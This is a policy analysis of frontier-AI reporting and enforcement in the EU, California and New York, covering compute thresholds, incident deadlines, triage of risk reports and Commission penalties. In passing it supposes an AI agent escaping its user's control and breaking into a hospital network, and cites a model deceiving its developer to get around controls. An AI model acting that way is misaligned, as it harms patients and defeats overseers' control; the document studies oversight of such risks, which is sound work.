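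California defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the EU defines systemic risk, and its definition does not include mass manipulation. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped with a weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

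California and New York go further than the EU on models that developers use internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, though a developer in California can choose a different "reasonable" schedule. An official in California could therefore learn about a powerful unreleased model from a routine filing. The EU's Code also covers development and internal use, but it ties the main report to a release.

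New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the amendment that finalized it on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's law but requires more. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the oversight office in the Department of Financial Services must approve any change to the three-month schedule.

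The New York office can also write rules and add reporting requirements, so developers' duties in the state may grow without a new statute. Large developers pay for the office in proportionate shares. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which consists mostly of names, addresses, owners and contact details. The office does not judge whether a model is safe before accepting the statement.

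| Where | What recurs | How often | Who receives it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | Review of the safety framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | AI Office, for any updated framework | Summary, only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| EU, under the Code | Model report | At release, on material changes, and every six months for the most capable models | AI Office | Summary, only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
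| EU, under the Code | Serious incident report | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, then every four weeks until resolved, with a final report within 60 days after that | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No |
| California | Review of the safety framework | Yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | The public | Yes, with redactions |
| California | Transparency report | With each new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | Yes, with redactions |
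| California | Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| California | Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 |
| New York | Framework review and transparency report | As in California | The public | Yes, with redactions |
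| New York | Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| New York | Critical safety incident report | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same office, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2028 |
| New York | Disclosure statement | Every two years, or when the model's ownership or other reported facts change | The same office | List of developers that have filed |

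The AI Office sees much more than the American public does, but European citizens may see very little. In the American states, a journalist or a rival company can compare a developer's current framework with last year's.

### One model's year

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the Code trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it in Europe, California and New York on 1 March 2027. It must settle its framework by 15 February. Outside evaluators who want the full 20 business days have to start by 1 February. On release day, the developer sends the AI Office its model report, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also publishes a transparency report on its website, and one version can satisfy both states. In the model report, the developer states that the risk is acceptable as long as the model cannot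 browse the web without supervision.

On 1 June the developer wants to add a web browser and permission to run code. This removes a condition it relied on, so under the Code it must complete a full assessment and update its report before customers get the new version. The states require a new transparency report only if the developer has "substantially modified" the model, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides that.

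On 10 September the developer's staff learn that an agent running on the model escaped its user's control and broke into a hospital network. Patient monitors failed for an hour and a patient was injured. The developer must notify New York by 13 September, the AI Office by 15 September under the five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches, and California by 25 September. If the developer resolves the incident on 20 October, its final report to the AI Office is due by 19 December. The developer must also consider whether the break-in undermines the reasoning in its model report, and update the report if it does.

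If nobody had been hurt, the developer would probably still have to report to the AI Office within five days, but might not have to report to either state. The states' definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could therefore fall outside both state laws. This gap is serious because supervisors could learn a lot from near misses, which are much more common than catastrophes.

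The next routine model report is due by 1 December, six months after the June update. The developer must review its framework by 1 March 2028 for the EU and at least once a year for each state. It also sends each state about four summaries of risk from internal use over the year.

### New decisions and old documents

When a duty recurs because something has changed, the developer usually has to make a decision. In June it had to decide whether a model with a browser was still safe enough to sell, and an honest answer might have delayed the product. In September it had to decide whether its safeguards had failed and what to do about it. A developer can avoid such decisions only by denying that anything important has changed, so officials should closely examine how each company defines a "material" change or a "substantial" modification.

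Duties that recur on a fixed schedule are easier to meet by reusing old text. California requires a yearly review of the framework but an update only "as appropriate", so a company can review its framework, decide that it needs no changes, and publish nothing. Renewing New York's disclosure statement may involve little more than checking who owns the company. The summaries of internal use cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a developer that has made no new assessment may have little to send. But if the developer has promised regular assessments in its framework, skipping them would break the law.

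The EU's yearly review is more demanding. The developer must consider whether the framework will suit how it expects to build and sell models over the next 12 months. It must also list each time it failed to follow the framework, explain why, and plan fixes for any failures that could happen again. A company could answer dishonestly, but it could not simply reissue last year's answer if it had broken its own rules since then. The AI Office does not automatically get the list and may have to ask for it, because the Code's notification duty covers the framework and its updates but does not mention the review.

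The six-month model report must rest on a full assessment, but the developer can reuse earlier parts that are still appropriate. The samples of inputs and outputs are the hardest part to reuse if the developer has run new tests, and the AI Office can ask for more of them. Six-month updates are required only for a company's most capable models, so a developer that releases a better model every few months may never have to make one for its older models, even if hospitals and banks go on using them for years. The developer would still have to watch the older models for incidents and material changes, but nobody would check their reports on a fixed date.

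The Code's most promising safeguard against developers reusing old documents is its requirement that frameworks and tests be at least "state of the art". A framework that met this standard in 2026 may fall short in 2028 if it is unchanged and other developers have found better methods. California and New York have no requirement as strong, and a company there can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change with a justification and follows the weaker version. The EU standard will only work if officials know enough to recognise the state of the art and are willing to tell a company that it has fallen behind.

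### Which models the duties cover

These review dates matter only for models that the law covers. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, while California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Training computation is a convenient legal test because developers can estimate it before training begins. However, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it only as a first filter, because it measures risk imperfectly.

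Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, those models fall below California's threshold for "frontier models". The law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the result could depend on what Anthropic included.

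Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer, because a company needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer. But the law does not require it to publish transparency reports for its models below the threshold. California encourages developers to report critical incidents involving such models but does not require it. The whistleblower section covers foundation models of any size, so it still protects employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk from a smaller model. A company that built frontier-level models without ever crossing 10²⁶ operations would not be subject to any of the developer duties.

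The American threshold already fails to cover at least one leading developer. Anthropic can still publish the same reports by choice, but a company might drop voluntary reports when a rival gets ahead. In January, New York will start enforcing a law with the same gap.

The EU's lower threshold covers more models than California's, including any trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate smaller ones. But better training methods are making this threshold less effective too. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, the computation needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, dropping below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. The trend may not continue at that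 speed, but it is fast compared with the time it takes to amend a law.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had the opposite worry, that the threshold would cover too many models. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years. Most would be well behind the frontier and would take up the time of a small staff. The experts suggest that the Commission raise the threshold, let developers contest the presumption quickly, consider measures of capability, or announce that it will concentrate on risks specific to the most advanced models.

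Raising the threshold alone would be a mistake, because a European threshold of 10²⁶ would remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models released in 2026. Letting a developer show that its model is well behind the frontier is safer, though the AI Office would have to spend time on each request.

### Alternatives to counting operations

California's law sets out criteria for a better test. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A test based on computation is easy for developers to apply in advance but hard for outsiders to check. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been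 too high, so outsiders may have believed that the law covered models it didn't.

A test of what a model can do would measure the danger more directly than a computation threshold does. But developers would learn the result only after paying for training, and the score would depend on how hard the testers tried. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that developers would also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Capability tests therefore seem better suited to adding models that the computation threshold misses than to replacing that threshold.

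OpenAI proposed another measure in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers compare models by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the main phase of training, and before teaching the model to reason or follow instructions. An employee of the evaluation group METR, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was a much better guide than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently.

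In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the data but objected that perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, and that scores are hard to compare between companies that divide text into units differently or train on different data. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later and was far more capable. A law based on perplexity would have missed most of that progress. Perplexity scores could still be useful to a supervisor who collected them from the same company every six months.

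In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measures that concern the company more than any one model. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists them as the share of AI research that Anthropic's models lead, how well the company monitors its internal agents, and how it divides its computing power. Claude had led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and had some part in more than 90%. In one week in July, 6% of the computing power for that work went to safety.

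These figures would make poor legal thresholds because somebody has to judge when an AI "leads" a piece of work, and a company could call ordinary product testing safety research. The figures would be much more useful in regular reports, with fixed definitions and underlying records that officials could check. A fall in the 6% figure would show that safety work was no longer keeping pace with the rest of the company's research. None of the three regimes now requires a developer to report it.

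The simplest repair to the American laws would be to use the computation test only to decide which companies to cover, not which of their models. This is close to the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention. Once a large developer had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, its duties would apply to all its advanced models, including efficient ones below the threshold. Legislators would still have to define "advanced", or the developer would have to write reports on trivial models. They would also need another way to cover a company that has never crossed the threshold, perhaps a spending test or a power to designate developers, similar to the Commission's power to designate models.

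## Choosing which risk reports to investigate

A large developer that follows the EU's Code sends the AI Office a safety framework, regular model reports and a notice of each serious incident. Employees, business customers and outside scientists can also raise concerns. Officials must decide which of these to look into first, and their choices may influence developers as much as the written duties do. If a company learns that officials don't follow up on a certain kind of report, it has less reason to spend money on the risks those reports describe.

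### Who can tell the AI Office what

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems built on them. A concern about a model therefore has to reach the Commission before anyone can act on it under the AI Act. How it can get there depends on who raises it.

Developers use an online platform called EU SEND to file the documents listed in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*: notifications that a model poses systemic risk, requests to reconsider that classification, reports of serious incidents, frameworks and model reports. Companies that have not signed the Code also use the platform to explain how they intend to comply. Nobody knows more about a model than its developer, but the developer has good reason to understate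 its own failures. The Commission has tried to reassure companies that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a legal commentary from act legal, compares this to EU data-protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a sanction, but adds that the principle is untested for AI.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to a developer, such as employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). They can report harmful practices or violations of the Act anonymously, and officials can ask them follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This channel is the most likely to reveal that a developer's own report is false. An outside researcher who finds a flaw but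 has no working relationship with the company cannot use it. Legal protection against retaliation applies from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), but an EU directive may not do much to help an engineer in San Francisco.

A downstream provider can complain that a developer has broken Articles 53 to 55, which contain most of the duties for general-purpose models. In the hypothetical hospital case, the software firm could complain that the developer had withheld documentation of the model's limitations. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires a signed form that names the firm, gives reasons and includes enough information to assess the claim. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that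 the developer can read the file when it defends itself, and that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the case. Under those conditions, few firms will want to accuse a supplier they depend on. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission "may" open proceedings but does not have to. If it opens them because of a complaint, it must hear the firm before closing them.

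Members of the public have the least direct access. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* covers only AI systems for which the AI Office is solely responsible, and it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. According to PPC Land, the systems covered are mostly those whose maker also developed the underlying model and those inside very large platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. Someone could complain about ChatGPT as a product, but not that OpenAI had tested the underlying model badly. A patient in the hypothetical hospital could not use this tool because different companies made the model and the software. The patient would have to go to a national authority, which must take complaints into account under *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (Springlex, 2024). A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) allows that authority to ask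 the AI Office to investigate the model.

Scientific advisers have the strongest position. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page. Under the Commission's *Article 90*, they can send the AI Office a formal alert if a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. They cannot use an alert for a problem confined to one hospital. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, an alert needs a majority of the panel, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. A third of the panel can also back a request that the Commission demand information from a developer, though the Office may refuse.

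Experts get a decision by a fixed date. The Commission promises people who use the two complaint channels a reference number and confidentiality, but its descriptions of those channels give no date for a decision. EU procedure therefore favours expert reports even before officials compare any reports.

### Four ways to work through a queue

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a supervisor who receives more reports than it can handle. They had some reason to expect an overload. An OECD monitor recorded about 20 AI incidents a month in 2018 and more than 500 by late 2023, and privacy regulators had struggled to keep up with complaints under EU data-protection law. The paper's projections for 2030 range from fewer incidents than in 2024 to more than 2,500 a month, too wide a range for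 planning staffing. Gómez and Fernández Llorca work at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which helps to run the scientific panel's secretariat, but the paper does not represent the Commission's position.

The simulated reports come from online communities, crowdsourced public tests and expert groups. The online communities include Reddit and Discord groups where users discuss a model's faults and share ways around its safeguards. The public tests include an event at the DEF CON hacking conference where more than 2,000 people tried to make models misbehave. The simulation does not include developers or whistleblowers, although they are probably the AI Office's most important sources.

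Every report has a cost, which is the effort officials need to deal with it. It also has an accessibility between 0 and 1, for how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem, and a potential damage, for how bad the consequences would be. The numbers vary randomly around these values:

| Source | Reports a month | Typical cost | Average accessibility | Damage scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
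| Online communities | 25 | 4.5 | 0.71 | 100 |
| Organised public tests | 12 | 7.4 | 0.50 | 200 |
| Experts | 5 | 20.1 | 0.29 | 500 |

Damage follows a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. The very large values are most common among expert reports. Experts send about one report in eight, but their reports account for just over a third of the work because some take a lot of work to handle.

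Cebrian and colleagues chose these values to resemble the findings of earlier studies and did not fit them to a supervisor's records. They also assumed that communities report privacy problems, misinformation, bias, content moderation and poor user experience, but never security or alignment (whether a model does what its makers intend). Experts were assumed to report security, alignment and long-term effects on society, among other things, but never privacy or bias. These are strong assumptions, because someone who is not an AI safety expert, such as a system administrator, could notice an AI agent inside a hospital's network and file the most important report of the year.

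The simulated supervisor spends three months observing how much work the reports create, and has the capacity to do half of it. About 42 reports arrive each month, so a supervisor who took them in the order they arrived could deal with about 21. After a year, officials would be opening six-month-old reports, so there would be little point in making developers report the most urgent incidents within two days.

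The paper compares four policies. The supervisor can take reports in order of arrival, pick them at random, choose those with the highest priority, or balance priority against variety so that no type of risk disappears from view. The priority score is

p = ln(1 + a·d)

where a is accessibility, d is damage and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm compresses large numbers. Once a·d is well above 1, making it ten times larger adds only about 2.3 to the score.

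Cebrian and colleagues simulated each policy 100 times. Each simulation covered 15 months, including the observation period. The table gives their averages for the reports the supervisor processed, and its last column divides average damage by average cost.

| Policy | Cost | Damage | Score | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 8.60 | 181 | 3.25 | 21 |
| Random | 8.17 | 205 | 3.22 | 25 |
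| Priority-based | 11.18 | 559 | 4.81 | 50 |
| Diversity-prioritised | 9.67 | 458 | 4.54 | 47 |

Priority-based selection favors damaging reports by design, and the reports it picked were about three times as damaging as those picked first come, first served. Damaging reports take more work, however, so the advantage per unit of officials' effort was only about 2.4 times.

The comparison between the priority-based and diversity-prioritised policies is more useful, because a real supervisor might plausibly choose either. Prioritising diversity lowered the average damage per report by 18%, but the damage per unit of effort by only about 5%. If reports to the AI Office resemble these, it could monitor neglected types of risk with little loss of efficiency.

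These differences may be partly due to chance. First come, first served and random selection both ignore damage, yet their averages differ by 13%, probably because of a few very large values. The paper's statistical tests show that the four policies are not all the same, but they do not compare priority with diversity directly.

The paper's damage scales are also inconsistent. They are 200 for organised tests and 500 for experts in the main text, but 150 and 250 in the supplement. The reported averages fit the main text better. If damage can be close to zero, as the low average scores suggest, randomly selected reports should average about 206 in damage with the main text's values and 132 with the supplement's. The reported average for random selection was 205. With the supplement's values, expert reports would have had a smaller advantage.

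### One expert report or four complaints

The definition of "highest priority" matters a great deal. Suppose the supervisor has 20.1 units of capacity left this month. An expert has reported a flaw that is hard to exploit but could do serious harm (a = 0.3, d = 1,000), and investigating it would take 20.1 units. Four users have each reported a milder problem that is easier to run into (a = 0.7, d = 150), and investigating each report would take 4.5 units. The expert's report scores ln(301), or 5.71, and each user's report scores ln(106), or 4.66.

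Under the paper's equation for priority-based selection, the supervisor chooses whichever set of reports has the highest total score without exceeding its resources. The four user reports together require 18 units and score 18.65, well above the expert's report, so the supervisor chooses them. A supervisor who instead ranked reports by individual score would take the expert's report and have no resources left for the others.

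The logarithm causes much of this gap. It doesn't affect a ranking, because a larger a·d always gives a larger score, but it greatly affects sums of scores. Without it, the users' reports would total 420 against the expert's 300, and the expert's report would score higher than that total if its damage were above 1,400. With the logarithm, its damage would have to be above 420 million. A supervisor who followed the equation would almost never spend a month on one catastrophic risk while there were small complaints to investigate.

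The simulations seem to have ranked the reports instead. Maximising the total score favours low-cost reports, so the average cost of the processed reports should have fallen below the 8.60 of first come, first served, but it rose to 11.18.

Ranking has its own weakness because it ignores cost. A report scoring 5.71 would rank above one scoring 5.70 even if it took a hundred times as much work. Dividing a·d by cost, without the logarithm, would avoid both problems, though in this example it would still favour the users. No formula settles which report to choose, and an official might still reasonably pick the expert's because four moderate harms may be easier to repair than one severe one.

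The simulated supervisor also knows the accessibility, damage and cost of each report before starting work on it. Real officials have to guess, often relying on an estimate from the developer or the person complaining. If the guesses are noisy, many of the top-ranked reports will be ones whose damage somebody overestimated. People who want attention will also learn to exaggerate the damage.

### How neglect could feed on itself

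The simulation's results so far concern only which reports get processed. For the longer term, Cebrian and colleagues add two equations. The first describes how willing each source is to report. Its incentive level, I, changes every month:

I next month = I × [1 + γ(π − β)]

Here π is the share of the source's reports that the supervisor processes, β is the share that reporters expect it to process, and γ is how quickly they react. The incentive always stays between 0.5 and 1.5.

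Suppose the supervisor processes 20% of community reports, people expect 50%, and γ is 0.1. (These values are illustrative. The paper states the limits of 0.5 and 1.5 but not these values.) The incentive then falls by 3% a month, from 1 to 0.69 after a year, and reaches the lower limit after about 23 months. If the number of reports falls in proportion, communities that sent 25 reports a month will send about 17 after a year. If the supervisor also processes 80% of expert reports, the experts' incentive will rise by 3% a month and reach the upper limit after 14 months. An expert report typically takes more than four times as much work as a community report, so the extra expert reports will leave even less time for everybody else's.

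The other equation is for how often each type of risk occurs, O:

O next month = O − eM + δ

M is the number of reports about that risk that the supervisor processes each month, e is the amount by which each report reduces the risk, and δ is the amount by which the risk rises again every month. O also has an upper and a lower limit. With invented values of 0.02 for e and 0.05 for δ, the supervisor has to process more than 2.5 reports a month to reduce the risk. If it processes four a month, a risk that starts at its upper limit of 1 falls to 0.70 in ten months.

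When Cebrian and colleagues combined the two equations, experts reported more over time, while communities and organised tests reported less. Security and alignment risks declined, but problems with user experience and content moderation returned. The supervisor would see fewer complaints about these problems as they became more common, and might conclude that it had chosen its priorities well.

This is a plausible danger, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The incentive equation does not suit the online communities the paper has in mind. People who share ways around ChatGPT's safeguards on Reddit would probably carry on even if no regulator ever replied, because they are not waiting for a reply. The equation is more convincing for the AI Office's formal channels, where a complaint takes effort and is addressed to officials. A software firm that risked its relationship with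 a supplier by complaining and heard nothing back would probably never complain again, which is a much sharper reaction than a 3% decline. In the simulation, no source can lose more than half its starting incentive.

In the risk equation, every processed report reduces risk by the same amount, however serious the problem. Ten complaints about one confusing button would reduce risk ten times as much as one report of a flaw that lets strangers steal medical records. Cebrian and colleagues describe how processing a report could help, for example by leading to a patch or a better filter, but they assume that this happens. Their simulation includes no developers who refuse to act, delay, or fix only the reported case.

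The equation also rules out lasting change, because it assumes that the risk always returns once officials stop processing reports. In the invented example, if they stop after ten months, the risk rises by 0.05 a month and is back at its upper limit six months later. Other values for e and δ would change only how long this takes. The simulation therefore cannot show whether a developer would keep up better practices after officials had moved on.

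### What the chat records test

Cebrian and colleagues also applied their method to WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to April 2024. They used 152,296 conversations identified as toxic and treated each one as a risk report. They based most of the numbers on ratings from Detoxify, a program that rates text for insults, threats, obscenity and similar content. Damage was 500 times a conversation's highest rating, and cost was five times the sum of its ratings, with a minimum of 1. Accessibility was the number of exchanges divided by ten, capped at 1.

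The test compared only the priority-based and first-come policies. With priority, the supervisor handled costly, high-scoring conversations early and left less costly ones until the end. The result confirms that sorting by score puts high scores first, and that real conversations vary enough for the order to matter. It cannot confirm the effects on reporting or risk, because nobody had sent these conversations to a supervisor and no user or developer reacted to the program's ordering.

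The data are also a poor stand-in for systemic risk. A long, obscene argument with the chatbot could have a rating of 0.95 and ten exchanges, for a score of about 6.2, close to the maximum. A polite two-exchange request for help with growing a dangerous virus might have a rating of 0.01 and score about 0.7, or might not have been in the toxic subset. Since damage and cost come from the same ratings, the more damaging conversations also tend to be more expensive.

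A smaller test used ToxicChat, a set of 10,165 annotated conversations from another chatbot's public demonstration. The processed conversations scored an average of 0.63 with priority and 0.57 without, on a different scale from the main simulation. The gain was modest, about a quarter of the typical spread between conversations.

The paper contains one piece of evidence about a real developer. In June 2023 OpenAI updated ChatGPT to make its safeguards harder to get around, and the number of new prompts for doing so fell in data collected from online communities. Cebrian and colleagues call this update a form of corporate regulation and project how the number would have grown without it. But OpenAI was changing its own product, and the paper does not mention any supervisor asking for the change. The paper's supplement notes that users were moving sensitive prompts from public forums to more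 private ones, so some of the fall may only reflect prompts becoming harder to find.

The paper acknowledges these limits, describing its work as a simplified model and calling for data from real supervisors, including long-term studies of the results of different policies. The AI Office could supply such data in a few years if it starts recording now which reports it investigates, which it sets aside, and what happens to the risks in both groups.

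### Adding a developer who makes decisions

To show how triage affects long-term risk management, the simulation would need to include a developer who guesses what officials will examine and then decides how much to spend on each risk. Suppose a safeguard against leaks of private data costs €2 million a year, and a developer without it would lose €50 million in repairs, delays and penalties if officials investigated. On financial grounds alone, the developer should keep the safeguard if the chance of an investigation is above 4% a year.

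If the supervisor investigates only the highest-scoring reports, and complaints about privacy never score high enough, the chance of an investigation is zero and the developer saves its €2 million by dropping the safeguard. If the supervisor also investigates a random 5% of the remaining reports, a single complaint has a 5% chance of being investigated, and the chance that at least one of ten separate complaints is investigated is about 40%. The developer would then keep the safeguard even if officials never investigated a privacy complaint. Supervision can therefore reduce risks that officials have not examined. The simulation leaves out this effect, because in it a risk falls only when the supervisor processes a report about it.

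The developer would also have to decide what to report, and a triage rule based on severity depends partly on how the developer describes an incident. If frank reports lead to months of questions while vague ones get low priority, companies will learn to be vague. Wills's suggestion that supervisors be more lenient with companies that volunteer bad news would help, but officials would have to treat frank and evasive reports differently even when the incidents were equally serious.

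To be realistic, the simulation would also need a separate rate of decay for each kind of safeguard. Some safeguards, such as a monitoring system built into the training software, might last for years after officials lose interest, while others might disappear in the next reorganisation. Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers, so the best available estimates would come from field studies of inspections in other industries.

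Finally, many reports can have the same cause. The simulated reports arrive independently, but a few developers make the most widely used models, and one careless update can produce a thousand complaints in a day. One repair can also resolve all of them, so an overload is less worrying than it first appears, as long as somebody recognises that the complaints share a cause.

### Triage that leaves room for neglected reports

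The most direct remedy for neglect is to reserve part of the supervisor's capacity for each source or type of risk. In the simulation, the supervisor has about 181 units of capacity a month. Reserving 15% of it for online communities would cover about five of their 25 reports. The supervisor would have to reserve about 35% to process half of them, the point at which the incentive in the earlier example stops falling. That is a large share for mostly minor reports. A small reservation makes more sense for channels that produce few but valuable reports, such as complaints from downstream providers.

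Random samples take fewer resources than a reservation and, unlike a reservation, show officials what they are missing. If the AI Office investigated 60 randomly chosen reports from the pile it had set aside and found nothing serious, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of the rest were serious. If it found several serious ones, it would know that its scoring was wrong. Developers also cannot predict which reports will be chosen, so they cannot safely ignore any subject. However, officials will spend much of their sampling time on trivial matters, and may find that hard to defend if they miss a serious incident in the same month.

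Replying to the person who reported a problem takes even fewer resources. The incentive equation uses the share of reports that the supervisor processes, but people may care more about whether anyone read their report. The whistleblower tool already lets people follow a case. The AI Office could do something similar for complaints, for example by telling a software firm that 12 others had described the same fault and that officials had raised it with the developer. This would encourage people to keep reporting, but it would reduce risk only if officials had really raised the fault with the developer. Obviously automatic replies would soon fail to convince people that anyone had read their reports.

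*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a different design, for models that developers use internally. A government coordinator would sort reports by severity, whether a security breach is confirmed or only possible, and whether similar signs have appeared at other companies. It would then pass each report to one of four specialist groups, which would handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree in advance on its first steps, such as cutting a model off from the network. This design would catch patterns that look minor at any one company and reserve expertise for each kind of danger. It would do little for ordinary users, because the reports would come from developers, testers, researchers and government evaluators.

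Mehta measures how much harm a model could do by multiplying its computation, autonomy and reach, so a very capable model in a sealed environment would score almost zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for any highly capable model. The priority score has the same problem. A flaw with a damage of 100,000 and an accessibility of 0.001 scores 4.62, just below the 4.66 of one ordinary complaint in the earlier example. With a minimum accessibility of 0.05 for the most severe risks, it would score 8.5. A minimum like this seems sensible for risks such as help with biological weapons, where one determined person may be enough to cause the damage. Officials would have to be strict about which risks qualified, or people would mention biological weapons just to raise the priority of their complaints.

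All these designs depend on officials being able to switch between different kinds of report. Agence Europe reports that the technical staff in the AI Office's safety unit have backgrounds in cybersecurity in particular. They are well placed to judge a report about hacking, but reserving a tenth of their time for biological risks would achieve little if none of them were biologists. The scientific panel could fill some gaps in expertise, since the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations.

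## Investigation, escalation and penalties

When a report worries the AI Office, officials usually begin by talking to the company. These talks are "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If they are not enough, the Commission can use its formal powers to demand information, test a model, request changes and impose fines. A developer that expects officials to go no further than demanding information has little reason to fear the other three powers.

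### From questions to fines

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to judge whether a company complies. The request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. A company's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

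Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to test a model itself, either because the company has provided too little information or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

Under an implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, officials' access can extend to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces), the machines it runs on, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what they do with the model. Otherwise, the developer could see which dangers they tested for and prepare its next model for the same tests.

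The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Few organisations are qualified to do this testing, and past contracts could count against many of them. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026).

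The third power is to request changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the AI Office cannot carry out a convincing evaluation, it therefore cannot request a specific safeguard, even if it has reviewed the company's documents. The text sets no such condition for a recall, although any request must be "necessary and appropriate". In an emergency, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens a case, if there is initial evidence of a violation.

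Binding commitments may be the most useful part of Article 93 for lasting change. During talks, a developer can offer specific measures against a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Under the July regulation, it can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or provided misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. OpenAI could, for instance, commit to keeping the monitoring of training runs that it added after the June breach in Australia. The commitment would still bind the company after the officials who negotiated it had moved on, though someone would have to keep checking compliance.

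Fines are the last step, and the European Commission's *Article 101* caps them at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for models, ignores or misleads officials, refuses access to a model, or fails to make a requested change. The Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code, so signing it may reduce a later fine.

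Before fining a company, the Commission sends it preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years to act, starting from the end of the violation if it was a continuing one. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. Developers therefore cannot rely on the Commission running out of time, but a fine may arrive long after the company has replaced the model in question.

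### The break-in at Hugging Face

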